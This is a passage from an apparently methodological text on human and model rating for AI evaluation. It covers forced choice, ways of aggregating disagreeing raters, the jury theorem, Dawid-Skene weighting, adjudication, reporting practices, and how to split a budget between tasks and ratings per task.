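Forced choice is the hardest cause to detect, because a rater who finds both answers reasonable leaves the same record as one who was certain. Guerdan and colleagues model what happens between a rater's opinion and the recorded choice:

observed choices = F(Eθ)

θ (theta) is the share of raters who hold each response set on careful reflection. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are "only Yes", "only No" and "both". E is a table of error rates, which gives the chance that a rater with one response set will report another because of a lapse. F is a table of forced-choice rates, which gives the chance that a rater picks each option from the set they have in mind.

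Suppose that 30% of raters accept only Yes, 20% accept only No and 50% accept both, and that nobody makes an error. If raters who accept both pick Yes 80% of the time, the share of Yes answers is:

0.30 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 70%

If they pick Yes only 20% of the time, perhaps because the instructions say "when in doubt, answer No", the share is:

0.30 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 40%

The raters hold the same opinions in both cases, but the majority changes from Yes to No.

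Errors change which answers a rater has in mind before the rater chooses one. Suppose that a fifth of the raters who would accept both answers overlook the case for No. Then 40% of raters have only Yes in mind, 20% only No and 40% both, and with the 80% rule the share of Yes answers rises from 70% to 72%. Known-answer checks can help an evaluator estimate E but not F, because a careful rater who is torn between two answers has made no mistake.

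An evaluator can't tell from raters' choices alone which answers they consider reasonable. A result of 70% Yes could come from the raters above, or from a group in which 70% accept only Yes and 30% accept only No. In the first group, 70% of raters think No is a reasonable answer, but in the second only 30% do. Adding more raters would make the estimate of 70% Yes more precise, but it wouldn't show which kind of group produced it.

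The simplest solution is to ask raters for response sets. Another is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. Without that instruction, raters may use "maybe" differently. Neither method shows why a rater accepts both answers, so the evaluator still needs written reasons to tell a vague criterion from missing context.

Forced choice also affects which model grader is selected, because evaluators usually pick the one that best matches people's forced choices. A grader that recognises the same reasonable answers as people do may rank below a worse grader that happens to break ties as people do. On one task about the fluency of summaries, the models that Guerdan and colleagues tested had between a 10% and a 53% chance of also accepting the positive answer when they had picked the negative one.

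The latest version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The researchers judged each model by how well it would perform in later use, such as filtering out toxic text or estimating how much of a system's output is toxic. A grader chosen by how well it matched forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than the grader chosen using response sets. In an example on the study's code page, the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks only fourth by the usual method.

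The 31% is the worst result, and it depends on an assumption. The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on what the models did. When they set the value near zero, so that people's choices reflected their full opinions, the usual measures lost less. It is still unknown where real raters fall in that range, and this probably differs from task to task.

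Finding out why raters disagree need not take much data. In their simulations, about 100 outputs rated with both a forced choice and a response set were enough to estimate F and choose a grader almost as well as with complete response sets. Raters may work faster on simple yes-or-no questions if they don't have to break ties, though on longer scales they would have more options to consider.

The estimate also makes the simplifying assumption that F is the same for every rater. If a cautious rater answers No whenever both answers seem reasonable and a relaxed one answers Yes, their ratings will differ consistently in one direction, and a variance-components model will count the difference as severity. Asking both raters for response sets would show whether they disagree about the outputs or only about which answer to choose when both seem reasonable.

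## Combining ratings that conflict

An evaluator usually needs one value for each output, even when the raters disagree. In the paracetamol table, output B scored 7 out of 10 by majority vote but would have scored 2 if the dissenter's judgment had been used instead. The right rule for combining ratings depends on why the raters disagreed, because a rule that removes careless mistakes can also remove a reasonable minority view.

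| Rule | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes-or-no criteria with one right answer | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Mean | Scores where every opinion should count | One wild score moves the result |
| Median | Scores with occasional slips | Ignores a lone rater who noticed a serious fault |
| Third rater for splits | Two ratings per output and one right answer | Mistakes that the first two raters share |
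| Discussion to consensus | Slips and overlooked evidence | Deference to a senior or confident rater |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | Many overlapping ratings from raters of uneven quality | Mistakes a shared error for accuracy |
| Dropping disputed cases | Tests that need certain answers | Removes the hardest cases |
| Keeping the whole distribution | Questions on which informed people differ | Needs many raters per output |

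Suppose five raters score a reply 8, 8, 8, 7 and 1. The mean is 6.4 and the median is 8. The median is better if the 1 is a typing error, but it hides the most important rating if the 1 came from the only rater who noticed a dangerous dose. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the rater's reason for the score.

On a yes-or-no criterion, a third rating can't overturn two that agree, so an evaluator can get the majority of three by adding a third rater only where the first two disagree. If they disagree as often as the HealthBench physicians did, this takes an average of about 2.2 ratings per case instead of 3 and gives the same results. The third rater must not see the first two ratings, or the result is one person's adjudication rather than a majority vote.

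### When a majority beats a single rater

Suppose three raters each judge a criterion correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 51.2% of outputs, and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. In general, if *p* is each rater's accuracy:

accuracy of a majority of three = 3p² − 2p³

If five raters judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time, and this approaches 100% as more raters join. This is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. When raters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and 31.7% with five.

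According to *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020), majority voting is the most accurate rule when the raters are odd in number, independent and equally accurate, and both answers are equally common. In rubric scoring, the answers are often not equally common. Suppose 95% of replies state the tablet limit and each rater is right 80% of the time. If two of three raters mark a reply "not met", the chance that it lacks the limit is only 17%. If all three do, the chance is 77%. An evaluator who wants an accurate count of failures should therefore require all three votes, but one looking for dangerous replies should reread any that two raters failed.

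The assumption that raters err independently often fails too. Suppose each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, but 10% of the outputs contain a mistake that no rater knows enough to notice. Each rater is then right on 89% of the remaining outputs. A majority vote of three raters is right on 86.9% of all outputs, a majority vote of five is right on 89.0%, and no number of raters can do better than 90%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

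Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a project to mark names in texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on their mistakes. Raters can also rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that members of many expert panels do this, so their votes are not independent in the way Condorcet's jury theorem requires.

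Training raters doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. For example, a joint training session can make raters more accurate but also teach them all to misread a criterion in the same way.

A majority vote improves accuracy less when raters share some of their errors. Under the model in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), if three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. That falls to 83.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and at a correlation of 1 the majority is no better than one rater. The study concerns trading signals from language models, where the correlation was 0.96. A majority of three was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that independent votes would have achieved.

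Evaluators can look for shared errors by testing a panel on items with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of model graders, simulates a panel whose members have the same error rates as the real graders but vote independently. The simulation also accounts for some items being harder than others. If the real panel's majority vote is less accurate than the simulated panel's, the real graders share errors. The same comparison would work for human raters, given enough items with known answers.

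### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Voting counts careful and careless raters equally. To weight them, the evaluator has to know how accurate they are, but without an answer key there is nothing to compare their ratings with. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records. Their procedure alternates between estimating the answers from the raters and estimating the raters from the answers. For a yes-or-no criterion, it works as follows:

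1. Guess the probability that each output meets the criterion, for example by taking the share of raters who marked it "met".
2. Use these probabilities to estimate two rates for each rater: how often the rater marks "met" when an output meets the criterion, and how often the rater marks "not met" when it doesn't. Estimate the share of all outputs that meet the criterion as well.
3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability for each output.
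4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers hardly change.
5. Record "met" for each output with a probability above 50%, or keep the probability itself.

For step 2, suppose the current probabilities for five outputs are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and a rater marked the first, second and fourth "met". The probabilities add up to 3.0, and those for the outputs marked "met" add up to 2.2. The rater's estimated rate of recognising good outputs is therefore 2.2/3.0, or 73%.

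In an example of step 3 adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter, three raters judge one output against a criterion that only 20% of outputs meet.

| | Marks "met" when the criterion is met | Marks "met" when it isn't | Rating of this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | met |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | met |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | not met |

The procedure multiplies the share of outputs in each category by the chance of getting these three ratings:

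criterion met: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

criterion not met: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the output meets the criterion is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although the raters voted 2–1 for "met". This is partly because few outputs meet the criterion. But even if half of them did, the probability would be only 34%, because Rater 3 is much more accurate than the others.

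The procedure also corrects for bias. If a rater marks 90% of outputs "met" regardless of their content, that rater's ratings cancel out of the calculation. A strict but consistent rater's ratings remain useful, because the procedure estimates that this rater's "not met" is weak evidence and "met" is strong evidence.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the procedure to crowd workers' judgements about the meanings of 45 words, with up to 25 judgements for each occurrence of a word. Collecting these judgements cost less than half as much as the conventional approach with trained annotators. The model assigned a high probability to most of its answers, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. But these probabilities come from the model itself and depend on its assumptions.

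Those assumptions are strong, because *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) says the model requires each rater to behave consistently throughout and, among items with the same true answer, to make errors independently of the other raters. Raters whose standards drift over a long project violate the first assumption, and raters who share blind spots violate the second. If most raters miss the same error, the procedure treats the one who noticed it as inaccurate and gives that rater less weight. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival method for model graders, warns that any such estimate inherits the biases all the graders share.

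The procedure also needs plenty of data. It cannot work with only two raters, because the counts in their two-by-two table determine three proportions but the model has five unknowns. Known-answer checks are a good supplement because they measure each rater's error rates directly.

### How the rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose five raters judge systems A and B on ten tasks. A's outputs pass 3–2 on every task. B's outputs pass 5–0 on seven tasks and fail 0–5 on the other three.

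| System | Score by majority | Score by mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10/10 = 100% | 30/50 = 60% |
| B | 7/10 = 70% | 35/50 = 70% |

The majority score is the share of outputs that most raters would pass, while the mean is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would pass a randomly chosen output. If the raters represent future users, the mean is more informative, because A would disappoint two users in five on every task.

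If the criterion has one right answer, taking the majority is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't explain why A's ten votes all split 3–2. If all ten outputs were good and each rater was independently right 80% of the time, the chance of that would be about one in eight million. More likely, some raters are applying a different rule or the criterion is vague.

Real rankings are often more stable than this. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored how far AI advice had strayed from the user's goal. The share of replies counted as bad was 7.2% if both raters had to give a score of at least 2, 7.8% if their average had to reach 2, and 15.5% if only one rater had to give such a score. The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between the three rules, so a reader could trust the ranking without knowing the rule but would need the rule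 to interpret the percentage.

Dropping disputed tasks would leave system A with no score. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes a strict version of this rule, which collects at least 12 ratings per item and discards the item unless the majority is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, 12 raters would have to split at least 10–2, and a panel of five would be too small even if it were unanimous.

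Requiring strong agreement can discard useful evidence. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) found that model graders' rankings matched experts' rankings less well when comparisons needed 90% or 100% consensus to count than when they needed only a simple majority. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) keeps disputed items and reports their results separately from those for agreed items, so readers can see how much a system's score depends on the easy cases.

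### Is there one right rating?

Jury theorems assume that an objectively correct alternative exists, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note in their chapter *Jury Theorems*. Researchers disagree about how often this is true of the things people rate.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, want test labels to be reliably correct. They think that collecting several labels per example can largely fix careless mistakes, and that planning and pilot studies can largely fix unclear guidelines. Legitimate disagreement remains, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". If a benchmark contains many such questions, a model that learns which answer the majority tends to give can outscore people who report their own view, and so look superhuman without understanding anything better. The simplest remedy, in their view, is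 to discard these examples along with the mislabelled ones.

There is good evidence that guidelines can produce a single standard. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
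|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving people a short definition made no difference, apparently because they fell back on their own views. Röttger and colleagues argue that the right instructions depend on the dataset's purpose. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs instructions that ask for raters' own views, while a company that enforces a content policy needs detailed guidelines. They criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the resulting labels neither represent opinions properly nor follow one rule consistently.

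In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without making the labels better. For example, one set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital from a sentence about her leaving to escape the chaos there.

Aroyo and Welty also found disagreement informative. Readers agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed a treatment relation. They disagreed about a sentence that only hinted at this relation, describing the wartime use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. Their disagreement was a correct sign that the second sentence was vaguer. But Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" is too strong. Whether a reply states the eight-tablet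 limit is a matter of fact, and when they compare the accuracy of experts and crowd workers, they assume that some labels are right.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) distinguishes errors from plausible variation. A majority vote makes sense for deciding whether an image contains a bird, but often not for deciding whether a comment is toxic. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) disagree with Bowman and Dahl in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. They argue that removing disputed items loses information and may raise scores while hiding how hard the task is.

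Basile, Cabitza and colleagues add that a majority vote can make the opinion of the largest group of raters look like a fact. If two of ten raters use a guide cane and eight do not, the majority could approve an image that every cane user considers wrong. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not help the cane users.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bowman and Dahl accept that some benchmarks should keep the distribution of labels, and Plank accepts that raters make errors. Genuine disagreement is hard to distinguish from error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models each rating as the rater's own belief about the right label plus an error in expressing it. Separating the belief from the error requires repeat ratings, like the pathologists' second diagnoses.

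A single standard is clearly right for a rubric criterion based on a fact. If the criterion depends on a policy, somebody has to choose the policy and write it down. If the criterion is whether a reply is comforting, the result is the distribution of ratings, and a majority vote discards most of that information.

Keeping the distribution, however, requires many raters per output. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of labels stabilised only at about 15 to 20 workers per sentence. If three of five raters pass an output, the 95% interval for the share of similar raters who would pass it is 23% to 88%. With 12 of 20, it is still 39% to 78%. Small panels can show, across many outputs, that raters disagree, but they cannot show exactly how opinion divides on a single output.

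### GrowLoop's two zones

In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Amap, a mapping company owned by Alibaba, want to measure how human-like a chatbot's conversation is. They try to apply a single standard only where people share one. Three experts independently scored 712 replies as 0 (fatal), 1 (poor) or 2 (good). All three agreed on 364 replies (51.1%), the *consensus zone*, where a model grader has to match their score. For the other 348 replies, the *divergence zone*, the grader's score only has to be plausible.

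Lin and colleagues developed the grader's rubric on a separate set of 200 unanimously scored replies, so they did not rewrite criteria to suit one expert's taste. When comparing pairs of replies from the consensus zone, the grader agreed with the experts, including on ties, for 78% of pairs, compared with 58% for the next best method.

Three experts are too few to identify the divergence zone reliably. If each expert makes a mistake on 10% of ratings, at least one will make a mistake on 27% of clear replies, and most of those replies will end up in the divergence zone. Conversely, if 70% of all experts would give a reply a 2 and 30% would give it a 1, three of them will agree by chance 37% of the time. More experts, or a second look at the disputed replies, would produce different zones.

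"Plausible" is also too weak a test as it stands. Lin and colleagues support it with two examples. In one, the experts gave scores of 0, 1 and 2, so any score would have matched one of theirs. In the other, all three experts found a reply acceptable, but the grader detected that it diagnosed the user and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. This catch is useful, but it raises a doubt about the consensus zone. If three experts can miss such a fault, they can also miss it when their scores agree, and the grader would then have to repeat their mistake.

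A better test would mix the grader's scores and reasons with people's, and with some deliberately unreasonable ones, then ask new experts which they would accept. Raters' response sets would serve a similar purpose. Until someone runs such a test, the 78% applies only to the half of the replies on which people already agree.

### Who settles a dispute

Adjudication beats voting only if the adjudicator knows more than the raters or examines the outputs more carefully. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 32% of outputs and both be wrong on 4%. An adjudicator who is also right 80% of the time raises accuracy to 89.6%, the same as a majority vote of three such raters. A perfect adjudicator who sees only the disagreements raises it only to 96%, because no one reviews the outputs that both raters got wrong.

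When there is a single standard, Röttger and colleagues treat each disagreement as a sign that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. If a rater overlooked the tablet limit, anyone can settle the disagreement by pointing to the sentence that states it. If the rubric doesn't say whether "a couple more hours" counts as 4 pm, the person responsible for the rubric has to decide. That decision changes the rubric, so raters need to apply it to every output, including those they agreed on. Otherwise the same phrase could pass in one reply and fail in another.

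A specialist is not always the best adjudicator. Expertise is needed to judge whether a medical claim is true, but it can make it harder to judge what a text says. Aroyo and Welty asked medical experts and crowd workers which relations sentences expressed. One sentence mentions a physician who identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Experts recorded that haemophilia causes the joint disease because they knew it to be true, but the sentence doesn't say so. Crowd workers read more literally. Overall accuracy was 81% for the crowd and 79% for the experts, although the experts did better on seven of the 12 relations. The experts' worst result was 31% for "associated with".

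Expertise doesn't give anyone the authority to settle a dispute about values. Making psychiatrist A or C the adjudicator would have produced consistent ratings of a chatbot's boundaries, but also made one doctor's preference look like a finding. Röttger and colleagues warn that those who choose which belief to encode may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. The organisation that will rely on the score should make that choice openly, after consulting the people it affects.

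Discussion can also put pressure on raters to defer to others. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues mention people who feel intimidated in group debates, and the pilot study for DeepFact found that specialists deferred to whoever had labelled first. The Delphi method reduces this pressure by having people revise their judgements over several rounds, usually anonymously, after seeing a summary of the group's views. Evaluators can also take simpler precautions, such as collecting written reasons before the discussion, removing the raters' names from them and allowing "unresolved" as an outcome.

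### What to publish

If researchers publish only a majority or a mean, readers can't recover the individual ratings and combine them differently. Plank therefore asks researchers to release each annotator's labels for at least a small part of the data, with the annotators' reasons where possible. Individual ratings also matter for testing model graders. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that these graders can seem to match or surpass people when evaluators compare them only with pooled labels.

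A useful record keeps the original ratings next to the final one. For the disputed criterion on output B, it might look like this:

| Person | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | met | A couple of hours after 2 pm is 4 pm |
| Rater 2 | not met | Someone in pain might take it to mean 3.30 |
| Rater 3 | met | The timing is close enough to be safe |
| Adjudicator (the pharmacist who wrote the rubric) | not met | A reply must give a clock time or an exact number of hours |

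The record should identify each rater by the same code throughout, so that readers can see whether one person always dissents, and it should include the time of each rating. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of raters, their profession, experience and pay, the instructions they received, how the researchers combined the ratings, and what data they discarded and why.

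Publishing details about raters can compromise their privacy. In a panel of three psychiatrists, a specialty and a country of origin may be enough to identify one of them. Researchers can describe such a panel in general terms or share the details only with people who agree to keep them confidential. The ratings and the raters' reasons are usually safe to release if they contain nothing personal.

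With this record, a reader can see that the pharmacist's ruling lowered output B from 7 points to 2. A reader who thinks that "a couple" plainly means two can restore the 5 points.

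## Deciding how many tasks and raters to pay for

Showing how opinion divides on a single output can take 20 raters, and few projects can afford that for more than a handful of outputs. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between adding tasks and collecting more ratings per task. The best balance depends mainly on how much tasks and ratings cost and on what the evaluator wants to measure.

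### What human work costs

Writing the tasks and rubrics is usually the most expensive part. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of work on a benchmark for AI research reports. One person drafted each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used a little over 1,100 hours of auditors' time to build auditing tasks around invented companies. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) needed about 150 hours for the rubrics of a benchmark on editing PowerPoint slides.

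Simple judgements by crowd workers are far cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) spent $416 to have six people label whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants.

| Project | Human work | Result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, Zhang and colleagues | Over 2,800 hours | 101 tasks with 2,593 criteria | 28 hours a task |
| Huang, Babu and colleagues | About 1,100 hours | 90 tasks with files, answers and rubrics | 12 hours a task |
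| Gandhi and colleagues | About 150 hours | Rubrics for 120 tasks | 1.25 hours a task |
| Hakimi and colleagues | $416 | 5,000 labelled comments | 8 cents a comment |

These averages cover different kinds of work. The 150 hours exclude choosing and rewriting the tasks, and people only had to correct rubrics that models had drafted, whereas the research criteria were written without such drafts. The auditors' hours include helping to design a program that generates each company's records, so another 90 tasks would probably take less time than the first 90.

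Each rating cost about 5 cents, less than the 8 cents per comment, because some comments got more than one rating. All six workers labelled 250 of the comments, three workers labelled each of another 950, and one worker labelled each of the remaining 3,800, for a total of 8,150 ratings. In the main round, the researchers paid each worker for three hours to label about 1,100 comments, or roughly ten seconds per comment.

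Specialists cost much more, but few projects publish what they pay. The human work in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* cost about $48 an hour on average, and OpenAI used median wages to estimate $47 an hour for the GDPval graders. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) cite another paper's figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. They assume five minutes per rating, so at that rate each rating would cost about $42, and 8,150 ratings about $340,000.

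These prices explain why benchmarks written by experts often have only about 100 tasks, while crowd workers can label thousands of comments. They also limit how many raters there are and how many outputs they mark. The median HealthBench case had two raters, and the three experts who checked the MKA benchmark marked only 50 outputs. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model are an exception that few organisations could afford.

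### The best number of ratings per task

Suppose raters score a system's outputs from 0 to 1. Each task has a true score, which is the average that the output would get from a very large number of raters. Some tasks are harder than others, so the true scores vary, with variance *b*. Ratings of the same output also vary around its true score, with variance *w*. If there are *N* tasks and each gets *K* ratings from different people, the variance of the system's mean score is:

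(b + w/K) ÷ N

Adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance. Adding ratings per task reduces only the part that comes from raters.

If a task costs *c* to write and a rating costs *r*, the total cost is:

N × (c + Kr)

A budget of *B* therefore pays for B ÷ (c + Kr) tasks. Putting this in place of *N* gives:

variance = (b + w/K) × (c + Kr) ÷ B = (bc + wr + bKr + wc/K) ÷ B

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on *K*. As *K* grows, bKr rises and wc/K falls, but their product stays the same. The sum of two numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal, so the best *K* is the one that makes bKr equal to wc/K:

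K = √(wc ÷ br)

For example, let *b* be 0.04 and *w* be 0.09, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.2 between tasks and 0.3 between ratings of the same output. A task costs $300 and a rating $60, or about six hours and an hour and a quarter of work at $48 an hour. The best *K* is then:

√(0.09 × 300 ÷ (0.04 × 60)) = √11.25 = 3.4

With a budget of $48,000, the options are:

| Ratings per task | Cost per task | Tasks | Standard error of the mean score |
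|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $360 | 133 | 0.031 |
| 2 | $420 | 114 | 0.027 |
| 3 | $480 | 100 | 0.026 |
| 5 | $600 | 80 | 0.027 |
| 10 | $900 | 53 | 0.030 |

The standard error is the square root of the variance. To match the precision of three ratings per task, an evaluator would need to spend about $67,000 with one rating per task or $63,000 with ten. But two to five ratings per task work almost equally well, so the evaluator needs only rough estimates of *b* and *w*.

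A pilot study can provide estimates of *b* and *w*. Suppose three people rate the outputs for 20 tasks. The average variance among the three ratings of an output estimates *w*. The variance of the 20 task averages estimates *b* + *w*/3, because some rating noise remains in each average. If *w* is 0.09 and the task averages have a variance of 0.07, then *b* is 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04.

A published intraclass correlation can also provide a starting point. For a single rating, it is b ÷ (b + w), or 0.31 in this example, so the formula can be rewritten as:

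K = √((1 − ICC) ÷ ICC × c ÷ r)

The three psychiatrists' ratings of mental-health replies had correlations between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the quality they were rating. If a task costs five times as much as a rating, as here, the best number of raters per task, *K*, would range from about three for the quality they agreed on most to seven for the one they agreed on least.

**Testing several systems.** An expert writes each task once, but people have to rate every system's output. With *S* systems, each task costs *c* + *SKr*, and the best *K* is smaller by a factor of √*S*. In the example, the best *K* falls from 3.4 for one system to 1.7 for four. Builders of a benchmark meant for many systems should therefore spend more on tasks and collect fewer ratings of each output.

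Expensive tasks have the opposite effect, because it makes sense to measure an output more carefully when its task cost a lot to write. If a task takes 28 hours to write, as in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, it costs about $1,340 at $48 an hour. With the other numbers unchanged, the best *K* would be about seven for one system and four for three systems.

### How small a difference the budget can detect

Evaluators usually want to know whether one system is better than another. The *statistical power* of a comparison is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if the systems really differ by a given amount. Researchers often aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated difference.

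Two systems should attempt the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out. What remains is the variation in how much better one system is from task to task. Suppose this has a variance of 0.02. Each system's ratings have a variance of 0.09, so the ratings contribute 0.18 ÷ K to the variance of the difference on one task. Each task now costs $300 + 2K × $60, and the best *K* is:

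√(0.18 × 300 ÷ (0.02 × 120)) = 4.7

With five ratings of each output, $48,000 pays for 53 tasks. The standard error of the difference is √((0.02 + 0.18/5) ÷ 53), or 0.033, so the study has 80% power only if the systems differ by at least 9 points out of 100. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times the budget, or $192,000.

Many published gaps are smaller than that. On *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Google's Gemini research agent scored 67.7% and OpenAI's scored 66.4%, a gap of 1.3 points, with a model as the grader and partial credit allowed. If the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points, its standard error over 101 tasks is 1.5 points, which is larger than the gap. A study would need about 1,040 tasks to have 80% power to detect a true difference of 1.3 points. Writing that many tasks at 28 hours each would take about 29,000 hours.

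Rerunning a system on the same tasks is cheaper than adding new ones, but it can't replace them. On *FinancialAuditBench*, the best model passed 69.2% of 360 attempts, eight at each of 45 tasks. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 2.4 points. But the model passed all eight attempts on 20 of the tasks and only 44.5% of its attempts on the other 25. This difference between tasks means the standard error is at least 4.2 points. It is probably higher, because the tasks come from only six invented companies.

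### When the same few people rate everything

The variance formula assumes that each rating comes from a different person. In practice, a small group often rates every output, and a group that happens to be strict lowers the system's score on all the tasks. Let *v* be the variance in severity between raters, which is one part of *w*. If *J* raters share the work equally, the variance of the mean score is approximately:

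b/N + (w − v)/(NK) + v/J

More tasks reduce the first two terms, but only more raters reduce the last one.

Suppose *v* is 0.01, so that raters' average scores typically differ from the overall average by 0.1. With 100 tasks and three ratings each, the first two terms add up to 0.0007. If the same three people do all the rating, the last term is 0.0033 and the standard error is 0.063, more than twice the 0.026 from the simpler formula. Even with unlimited tasks, the standard error would not fall below 0.058.

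If 30 people shared the same 300 ratings, the standard error would be 0.032. The ratings would cost no more, but the evaluator would have to recruit and train 27 more people. That may be hard to justify when each person rates only ten outputs, so ten raters might be a reasonable compromise.

The variance components for HealthBench show how much the number of physicians can matter. The physicians' general severity had a variance of 0.0043. This would add a standard error of 0.005 to a system's mean score if 186 physicians shared the work equally, but 0.038 if three did.

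If each rater judges both systems' outputs for a task, a rater's strictness mostly cancels out in the comparison, but a preference for one system's style does not. If the CLINB panel favoured Gemini's style, giving the same panel more questions would have repeated that bias.

### Single ratings of more translations

Studies that compare adding tasks with adding ratings seem to contradict each other. The clearest support for adding tasks comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators checked every system's translation of each of the 181 source documents.

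The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing repeatedly from these ratings. They measured how often a second study ranked every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order. One rating for each of *n* documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of *n*/2 documents.

The variance formula predicts this. Both designs use the same number of ratings, and the comparison treats extra documents as free. When *c* is zero, the formula gives a *K* of zero, which in practice means one rating per task.

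The study also found that, with no extra ratings, rankings were much steadier when the same translator rated all the systems' versions of a document than when the researchers assigned versions at random. For English–German, this grouping roughly doubled the probability of a successful repeat. If an evaluator has already collected ratings without grouping them, it helps to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation.

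The recommendation of one rating has limits because the raters were experienced professionals and no translation had more than three ratings. The simulated repeats also drew on the same pools of seven and six translators, so they can't show whether other translators would have produced the same ranking.

One rating is also not enough if the score of each individual translation matters. Riley and colleagues cite a study by Graham, Baldwin and Mathur (2015) in which non-expert raters scored translations directly, and it took at least 15 ratings per translation to get scores that correlated well with the true ones. Errors in individual scores average out over the documents in a ranking, but not when someone wants to know whether a particular translation is good.

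### Why other studies call for 25 ratings or more

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. No existing dataset has enough ratings to test every combination of *N* and *K*, so they used a simulation:

1. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, such as those of 107,620 social media comments that five people each had rated for toxicity.
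2. They generated *K* human ratings for each of *N* comments from these distributions.
3. They generated *K* responses from an ideal system, A, whose answers follow the same distribution as people's.
4. They created a slightly worse system, B, by disturbing that distribution.
5. They calculated how easily a significance test could tell A and B apart, and repeated the process up to 10,000 times.

The study's main measure was absolute error, the distance between a system's average response to a comment and the average human rating of it. With 1,000 comments, a significant result required at least 25 ratings per comment, or 25,000 in total. When the total number of ratings was fixed, the test became more sensitive with fewer comments and more ratings of each, in some cases up to 100 ratings per comment.

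This result differs from the translation result largely because the measures differ. In a mean score, one rater's high rating can offset another's low one, so single ratings are noisy but not biased. Absolute error counts every deviation as positive, so deviations can't offset each other. The cost of tasks can't explain the difference, because Homan and colleagues also treated extra comments as free.

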